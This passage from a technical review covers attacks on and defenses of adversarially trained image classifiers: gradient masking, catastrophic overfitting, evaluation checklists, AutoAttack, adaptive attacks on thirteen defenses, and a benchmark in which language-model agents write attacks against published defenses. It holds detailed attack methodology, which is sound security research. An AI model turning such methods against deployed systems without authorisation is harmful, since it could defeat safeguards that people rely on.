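Tramèr and colleagues found this behaviour in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had trained on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The training used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network rates least likely, instead of lowering the probability of the correct class. At a budget of 16 levels, the trained network's accuracy under Step-LL was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, and its clean accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, little better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

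Tramèr and colleagues then measured the error rates of the two networks under several attacks with the same budget. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from an Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two smaller Step-LL steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one Step-LL step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

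Attacks on the adversarially trained network worked better with gradients from a different network than with its own. They also worked better when the first step was random than when it followed the network's gradient. Unlike in defensive distillation, the gradient hadn't vanished. It was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a nearly useless direction.

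The perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were also weak themselves. When Tramèr and colleagues tried them on an ordinary Inception v4, it misclassified 31.1% of the images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on an ordinary Inception v3. If the adversarially trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, those made on it should have been as harmful to other networks as those made on the ordinary one.

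### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM itself. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 levels. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10 were also, oddly, more accurate on FGSM-altered images than on clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step transforms the image in a simple, predictable way. A network can therefore learn to recognise the transformation and infer the label from it. When they trained and tested a network with Step-LL, which doesn't use the correct label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

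Label leaking is easy to miss when the attack also causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' early MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to raise accuracy under attack above clean accuracy for most perturbation sizes.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. Testing this way removes label leaking but not gradient masking, since the Inception v3 model with masked gradients had been trained on Step-LL, which is one of these attacks.

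### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is to take some of the training perturbations from other networks. These networks are already trained and their weights stay fixed, so the new network can't weaken their perturbations. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, replaces half the images in each batch with Step-LL examples made on either the current network or one of the fixed ones.

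The table gives error rates for Inception ResNet v2, a larger ImageNet network. The last column is the highest error rate across 20 transfer attacks from three networks not used in training.

| Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Step-LL on the network itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

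Ensemble training considerably reduced the error under transfer attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points compared with ordinary training. It also reduced the masking. On the network trained only on its own perturbations, Step-LL reached 8% of the loss that a many-step attack found. On the ensemble-trained network it reached 14%, close to the 17% on an ordinary network.

But better gradients didn't make the network robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, succeeded about as often against their network as against the masked Inception v3. They presented the method only as a defense against black-box attacks, and it held up fairly well against those at first. Their network won the first round of the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial examples, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all submitted attacks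 on an easy set of images.

They then published the network, which let other contestants attack it directly. Most of the final defenses were built on it. The defense with the best worst-case accuracy altered images at random before passing them to the ensemble-trained network. Its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 53.6%, a minimum that isn't directly comparable with the earlier average. The organisers ranked defenses by average accuracy, and the overall winner also scored 95.3%, but its accuracy under some attacks was as low as 11.8%.

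### Catastrophic overfitting

On CIFAR-10, training on FGSM examples often works for a while and then fails abruptly. *Fast is better than free* called this failure "catastrophic overfitting". *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one case in a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

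Until then, FGSM had approximated PGD very well, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. The gradients at an image and at a random point nearby had also been almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.95. Within an epoch the cosine fell to 0.05, so the gradient at the image no longer described how the loss changed even a short distance away.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved networks at much shorter intervals and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Over 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan's explanation is that the training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. When adversarial training starts to mask gradients, the network therefore gains clean accuracy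 and loses robustness, the reverse of the usual trade.

Pan also asks why training doesn't correct the mistake. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. If the loss is this flat, the network drifts into the degenerate solution because almost nothing in the training loss pushes it back, and that solution needn't be any better than the robust one. However, the 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is, because Pan trained with heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even when every prediction is right. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded also suggests a real gain on the training attack.

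The collapse also occurs in shallow networks and with training attacks other than FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine similarity between gradients at nearby inputs from 0.08 to 0.71. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure in training with a one-step version of DeepFool.

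### Random starts and shorter steps

The first popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. *Fast is better than free* tested several step sizes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The third column below gives the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value, calculated from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula.

| Start | Step, in levels | Typical change, in levels | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD |
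|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 8.0 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8 | 6.5 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 7.1 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 8.0 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

*Fast is better than free* suggested that random starts help because the training examples then cover the whole permitted range, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making PGD training move every value by the full budget too. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so covering the whole range can't be essential.

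They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. A random start followed by a step of size $\alpha$, cut back to the budget, changes each value by a root-mean-square amount of

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With a step of 16 levels this equals the full budget of 8, and training collapses as it does without a random start. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate for short perturbations, so they are harder to mask. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. (For both, they stopped training before any collapse.)

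Shorter perturbations only delay the collapse to a larger budget. With the recommended step size, training with random starts worked up to a budget of 9/255 but ended with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness but can leave clean accuracy much lower. In the first row of the table, it would have given 38.86% robust and only 71.14% clean accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead checks for a collapse every 20 batches and temporarily switches to PGD training when it finds one.

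Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients at nearby points disagree:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The masked solution needs a gradient that changes sharply near the image, which this penalty discourages. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse even at 32/255. Its clean accuracy was the same as that of 10-step PGD training, so preventing the masking also removed the apparent saving in clean accuracy. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

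### Remedies from 2026

*SORA*, the one-step method from Teymourian and colleagues, gets a similar warning signal with almost no extra computation. It compares the gradient that the attack uses with the gradient at the finished adversarial example, which training already computes to update the weights. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the two gradients began to deteriorate about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

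Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed network with FGSM at various step sizes. Accuracy stayed unexpectedly high at a step of 6 levels but dropped sharply at a step of 2, because the network had adapted to the size of perturbation it saw in training.

*SORA* therefore varies the size. It keeps a running average $v$ of how well the two gradients agree, equal to 1 when the loss is linear, and sets the largest step to

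$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big).$$

At a budget of 8/255, $v = 0.9$ gives the maximum limit of 16 levels, $v = 0.5$ gives about 10 and $v = 0$ gives about 5. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and this limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the adaptive part hardly mattered there. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures.

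| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (larger random starts) | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER (penalises abnormally easy adversarial examples) | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| *SORA* | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The FGSM row shows that a collapsed network doesn't always keep its clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues used one fixed configuration per method, which favours a method designed to work without tuning. They searched for better settings for the other methods but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other data sets. When they removed *SORA*'s adaptive step, accuracy on PathMNIST under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.69% to 89.93%.

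Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule and none did with it, though Pan notes that four runs can't exclude a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took about half the time. The comparison omits *SORA* and scores only the best network from each run, which hides collapses later in training. The reset also works only if the average is robust. It failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

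### Training on more attack steps

PGD makes the degenerate solution harder to reach because it recomputes the gradient after every short step. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a step of 2 levels has about a sixteenth of the error of a step of 8. To weaken PGD, a network would need misleading gradients all along the attack's path, from almost any random start. Recomputing the gradient also makes training slower. On the same hardware, *Fast is better than free* measured 105 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for 7-step PGD training and 25 seconds for FGSM training.

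More attack steps don't remove the degenerate solution from the objective, however. If an attack can miss the worst perturbation, training can still produce a network on which it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw collapses with 2-step PGD and with Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training, at larger perturbation budgets than with FGSM, but they report none with 10-step PGD.

Pan's collapsed networks show that a network can also resist multi-step attacks without being robust. One had 86% accuracy under 3-step PGD, but 10-step PGD defeated it. In another run, accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images although robustness on the test set had collapsed. Both networks were trained on one-step attacks, so they don't show that PGD training would have the same result.

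## How a defense is tested against an attacker who knows it

A tester who used only 3-step PGD would have called Pan's collapsed network robust. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious, because a properly working attack wouldn't produce them.

| Warning sign | Why it shouldn't happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | Iterative attacks are strictly stronger, so this one has probably got stuck |
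| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some images correctly classified | The attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class |
| Trying 100,000 or more random points finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | A useful gradient should lead to them far faster than chance |
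| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | A larger budget permits every smaller perturbation too |

Some of the networks described earlier gave such results. Ballot classifiers kept much of their accuracy under a standard attack that could alter the whole bubble, and the ImageNet network trained on one-step examples made more errors on perturbations generated using another network than on those generated using itself.

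A warning sign means the attack is missing adversarial examples, but there may be few of them at the budget that matters, as was the case with one of the ballot classifiers. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on their own network, which is one reason Athalye and colleagues believed its gradients were sound.

### Passing the checks with masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but designers of defenses began to treat passing its checks as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

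Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values each time it classifies an image, and learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. Popovic and colleagues compared a network using PNI with the same network adversarially trained without noise. They used 100 ImageNet classes and attacked with 10-step PGD, first using one gradient per step and then using EOT to average 25 gradients per step.

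| Budget | ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Without noise | 82.90% | 65.44% | not needed |
| 2/255 | With PNI in the weights | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| 4/255 | With PNI in the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At 4/255, the noise seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy but actually removes more than six. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise they tried, and the noise raised clean accuracy every time. A defense that appears to improve both clean and robust accuracy may therefore be giving up robustness for clean accuracy, as in catastrophic overfitting.

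PNI can pass the checks because its noise makes each gradient less accurate without making it point the wrong way. More steps still help the attacker. At 4/255, accuracy was 71.24% under single-step FGSM and 60.60% under multi-step PGD. The results therefore look normal even though every gradient attack is weaker than it should be.

However, the counterexample relies on the original PNI paper's claim that the defense passes all five checks. Popovic and colleagues don't report repeating the checks on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the list but concede that the expanded list may still miss some cases.

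### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its figures, is a fixed set of four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons. Using all four reduces the risk that a defense appears robust only because one attack works poorly against it.

| Attack | What it adds |
|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | Chooses its own step sizes |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Ignores the scale of the logits, and aims at nine wrong labels in turn |
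| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a budget |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, so it needs no gradient |

PGD uses a fixed step size, which is often a poor choice, so APGD adjusts the step size as it runs. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and 100 steps, it starts with steps of 16 levels. After step 22, if fewer than 17 steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It repeats this check after step 41 and then at shorter and shorter intervals, also halving the step size if the highest loss has stopped rising. The large early steps let it search the permitted range before smaller steps refine the best image it has found.

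The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with the problem that defeated attacks on defensive distillation. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For logits of 50, 20 and 10, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −30/40, or −0.75. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged, whereas the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would round to zero. The DLR loss becomes positive when another class has a higher logit than the correct one.

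*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compares the two changes on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with the usual loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss, so the loss mattered much more than the step size. In the main tests, the robust accuracy of 13 networks under AutoAttack was more than ten points below the reported figure.

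AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defense it tests. Three of its four parts follow whatever gradient the defense provides, and don't replace a step that has no useful derivative. If that gradient is useless, only Square Attack is left, with 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack's APGD did worse than ordinary PGD mainly on networks with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best. A fixed test can also miss weaknesses in a new design. For example, the apparent gain of *MeanSparse* under AutoAttack vanished under an attack written for that defense. The paper that introduced AutoAttack recommends it only as a minimal test for new defenses.

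Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also object that AutoAttack tests a single perturbation budget and doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. They ran a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and picked combinations that came close to the best results of the whole pool. They tested the largest combination on 13 robust networks that they hadn't used to choose the combinations. It did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 under the ℓ∞ norm and on 12 under the ℓ2 norm.

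However, the ℓ∞ differences were all below one point on their 100-point scale, and the scale itself comes from the pool that supplied their attacks. So AutoAttack seems close to the best that standard attacks can do against adversarially trained networks. These results don't show the same for unusual defenses, because even a larger fixed set of attacks isn't adapted to the defense being tested.

### Thirteen defenses that came with adaptive tests

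By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defense with an attack they called adaptive, up from about a third of defenses in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to check whether such testing was enough. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline network.

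Tramèr and colleagues picked each of the thirteen defenses to illustrate a different idea, so their success against all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. But they reported every defense on their original list, so they didn't select the failures afterwards. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

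None of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks required a new technique. The designers of the defenses had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to theirs. The new attacks were simpler than the designers' attacks, and usually came from finding the one or two parts of a defense that mattered. One defense, based on error-correcting codes, passed its output through $\log(\exp(y))$, which mathematically equals $y$ but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that function was enough to break the defense.

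Another defense runs three networks for every class, samples at random and combines four scores. Its designers' attacks couldn't reduce MNIST accuracy to zero even with a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same flat grey. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 50% with a budget of 0.3 by trying a few thousand random perturbations per digit.

The perturbations contributed little to this result, although it looks like the fourth warning sign. The scores varied so much from run to run that the defense also misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could have submitted the same digit repeatedly until the defense made a mistake. More sampling would correct this but slow classification, so the researchers looked for an attack that didn't depend on random variation in the scores.

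The study also found that many defenses made adversarial training worse when combined with it, as thermometer encoding had done.

### k-winners-take-all, from the paper to the attack

One of the thirteen defenses masks gradients on purpose. It replaces the usual activation function, which processes each value in a layer separately, with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k = 1$ and a layer's values are 0.50 and 0.49, the function outputs (0.50, 0). If a tiny change to the image then raises the second value to 0.51, the output jumps to (0, 0.51). With thousands of values per layer, such jumps are frequent, and an attacker can't use the gradient at one point to predict the output beyond a jump.

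The designers reported their strongest results with a version that keeps a tenth of the values. They claimed that a ResNet-18 using it on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues began by examining the paper. It assumed that attacks using gradients are always stronger than black-box ones, which is wrong for a network built to spoil its gradients. The paper tested only one black-box attack, transfer from a separately trained copy, and called it the strongest kind. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed on less than half of the images, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robustness.

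The evaluation also had smaller problems. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Some minimised the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, although the paper measured the ℓ∞ size. These attacks should have done much worse than the ℓ∞ attacks, but they often came within a few points of them.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by accident. So they plotted how the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score changes along a random direction from a clean image. The curve had flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the input, so each gradient described only the stretch where it was computed.

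This suggested an attack that samples a wider area. At each step, the final attack estimates the slope by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations, arranged in opposite pairs and about as large as the budget. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences in the loss, but the formula they print averages ordinary gradients instead. Using loss differences makes more sense here, because a jump in the loss shows up when values on either side of it are compared but may not show up in the gradients there.

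After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training keeps about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the new activation function removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The cause resembles the degenerate solution in one-step training, because the training attack couldn't find adversarial examples that a better search could find.

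The attack tries 20,000 perturbations in each of 100 steps, so it evaluates the network about two million times per image, or 400 times as often as AutoAttack's Square Attack. A standard test could hardly do that much computation for every network, and most networks would not need it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

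### Purification with diffusion and compression models

Purification defenses clean the image before classifying it, without changing the classifier. PixelDefend, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% accuracy, was an early example. Newer versions use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The defense adds some noise to the image, which should drown out the perturbation, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

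Diffusion defenses are attractive because they promise robustness without retraining the classifier. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on ImageNet for perturbations of up to 4/255. A diffusion defense by Nie and colleagues had 75.48% clean and 38.71% robust accuracy, and a later one by Lee and Kim had 66.21% and 42.15%. An adversarially trained network had 62.42% and 33.20%, so both diffusion defenses seemed better on both measures.

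Lee and Kim had defeated the earlier defense with a better attack. According to Räber and colleagues, they tested their own defense only with that attack and didn't design a new one for it. In a small test, Räber and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to around 20%, though at twice the budget.

Such tests are difficult because they take so much computation. Lee and Kim's defense takes over an hour to process 100 images on a good consumer graphics card, while the classifier alone takes half a second. A 400-step attack on 100 images would therefore take more than 16 days, not counting the time to compute gradients. High robust accuracy may just mean that nobody has had enough computing time to run a thorough attack.

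Räber and colleagues mainly studied compression models, which are much faster. These encode an image in a compact form and then reconstruct it, losing details that the defender hopes include the perturbation. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, while others are also trained for realism, so that the result looks like a natural photograph. A realistic model may lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible one.

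The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet behind five of these models, at a perturbation size of 8/255. The white-box attack computes gradients through the compression model. The last two columns use BPDA. The first of them treats the compression step as if it changed nothing, and the second replaces it with a network trained to imitate it.

| Compression model | Clean | White-box PGD | BPDA, no change | BPDA, imitation |
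|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC (realistic relative of Hyperprior) | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. It seems to lose no accuracy under white-box PGD, and almost none even at 16/255, yet an attack on the bare classifier that ignores the compression reduces accuracy to 27.16%. Both results are warning signs of masking. Räber and colleagues confirmed it by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, which left the attack about as effective as before.

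CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, held up better. In its realistic setting, the best attack in this comparison used gradients from a different realism setting and left accuracy at 21.18%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself, not gradient masking, makes the defense hard to attack.

Their further tests weaken the first part of this conclusion. The attacks in the table took only ten steps, and the realistic CRDR model lost most of its remaining accuracy when the attacks took more.

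| PGD steps | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 | Low realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% | 8.56% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% | 3.12% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.42% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.52% |

Realism helps at every number of steps, but at 8/255, 6.46% is very little robustness for a defense that also lowers clean accuracy to 62%, about 17 points less than with Hyperprior. The ten-step comparison with adversarial training is also misleading, because the realistic CRDR model lost nearly 18 points at 8/255 between ten steps and 400, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network lost less than two points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack.

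The argument that gradients are not masked is also incomplete. Räber and colleagues argue that because the attack succeeds almost completely at large budgets, the accuracy left at small ones must be genuine. Noisy gradients make that inference invalid, because an attack that often moves pixels the wrong way will still succeed with a large enough budget while missing adversarial examples at a small one. Räber and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies around attacked images, as the evaluators of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" did. The loss varied about equally in the two realism settings, which suggests that realism adds no masking. In both settings, however, it varied about six times as much as it did for the classifier alone.

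The study also revisits a defense that the same group proposed earlier in 2025, which compresses and reconstructs an image several times in a row. The defense had looked promising, but its robustness came largely from gradient masking and dropped significantly when the group attacked it with fewer iterations. Adding realistic CRDR to 11 of the best networks on RobustBench lowered accuracy in every case, so purification by compression doesn't seem to offer anything that an adversarially trained network lacks.

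### Language models as attackers

If every defense needs its own attack, testing depends on a small number of specialists. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defenses with public code, found 211 suitable ones, and got 46 running, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 easier ones from a self-study course, rewritten to be simple to analyse.

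The model receives the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images that fool the defense. It works as an agent, so it can write programs, run them and revise them after seeing the results. An attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

This threshold doesn't distinguish a false claim from a true but modest one. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarially trained network, with 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy, would count as broken although it keeps nearly half of its accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues say that succeeding on the benchmark doesn't definitively break a defense.

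In the version from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51 implementations, or 21%. Most failures came in the early steps, as the agent got only 31 defenses to run in a usable form and made only 22 of those differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

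The agent never found a repair when the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues made that kind of repair to turn a failed PGD run into a working attack on k-winners-take-all. Giving the models a published paper that explained how to break the defense didn't help much either.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only about 13% of the real implementations, so success on tidy code is a poor predictor of success on research code. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published at ICML in 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of real defenses and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. None of these models is newer than 2025, and the best score on real code rose quickly between the two versions, so 2026 models may do better.

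## Where adversarially trained networks still fail

Researchers say a network was "broken by a stronger attack" when an attack succeeds by searching better within the stated budget, using a larger budget, or altering images in a way the budget doesn't describe, such as shifting pixels. Only the better search refutes the defender's claim, but all three matter to someone deciding whether to rely on an adversarially trained network.

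### A better search within the same budget

The AutoAttack re-tests in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* included 25 CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. Sixteen scored less than six points below their reported robust accuracy, and the other nine scored between 11 and 40 points below. Both groups included adversarially trained networks.

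| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| PGD training, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% | −4.04 |
| TRADES (budget 0.031) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
| Training with extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | −23.01 |
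| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |

(The 47.04% is slightly higher than the 45.8% in Mądry and colleagues' own paper, so their network lost three points at most.)

The last four methods modify standard adversarial training, and their designers' attacks missed a great many adversarial examples. The results of the individual attacks in AutoAttack suggest why.

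| Training method | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR loss | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the attacker's choice of loss hardly matters. On the three variants, attacks with the usual loss overestimate robust accuracy by 27 to 40 points. Square Attack also beats the gradient attack with the usual loss on all three, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. So these variants mask gradients to some extent. All four variants also have higher clean accuracy than PGD training, and clean accuracy also rises when one-step training starts to mask gradients.

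Adversarially trained networks still keep 27% to 37% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network keeps none. Defenses that rely on masking alone do much worse. One re-tested defense, which replaces the usual training loss, fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00% on its own. Combined with adversarial training, it fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, about what PGD training achieves without it. So a masking defense that is broken usually had no robustness to begin with, whereas the original figure for PGD training was only a few points too high.

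Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. One ensemble method, tested at a budget of 0.02, kept at most 1.02% accuracy under attack both with and without adversarial training. Even TRADES may mask gradients at some settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which the masking depended on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight β. The review is not a reliable source, though, because it claims that AutoAttack found drops of more than ten points in most cases, when the count was 13 of 49.

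Newer general-purpose attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed. Scionis and colleagues attacked 30 robust networks, and none had an ℓ∞ robust accuracy more than half a percentage point below its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Components added to an already robust network deserve more suspicion, as with *MeanSparse*. RobustBench also lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 with an added block based on differential equations. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the original network reduced this to 64.20%. The original network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the block masked gradients without adding robustness.

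Adversarially trained networks still make many errors under attacks within the budget they were trained for. The best plain network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. It gets 632 wrong without any attack, so the attack causes the other 1,997 errors, about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, which leaves about 1,900 real failures. An attacker who can try five random images has a 78% chance of getting at least one misclassified. That is poor security, even though the robustness on the other images appears to be real.

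### Robust overfitting

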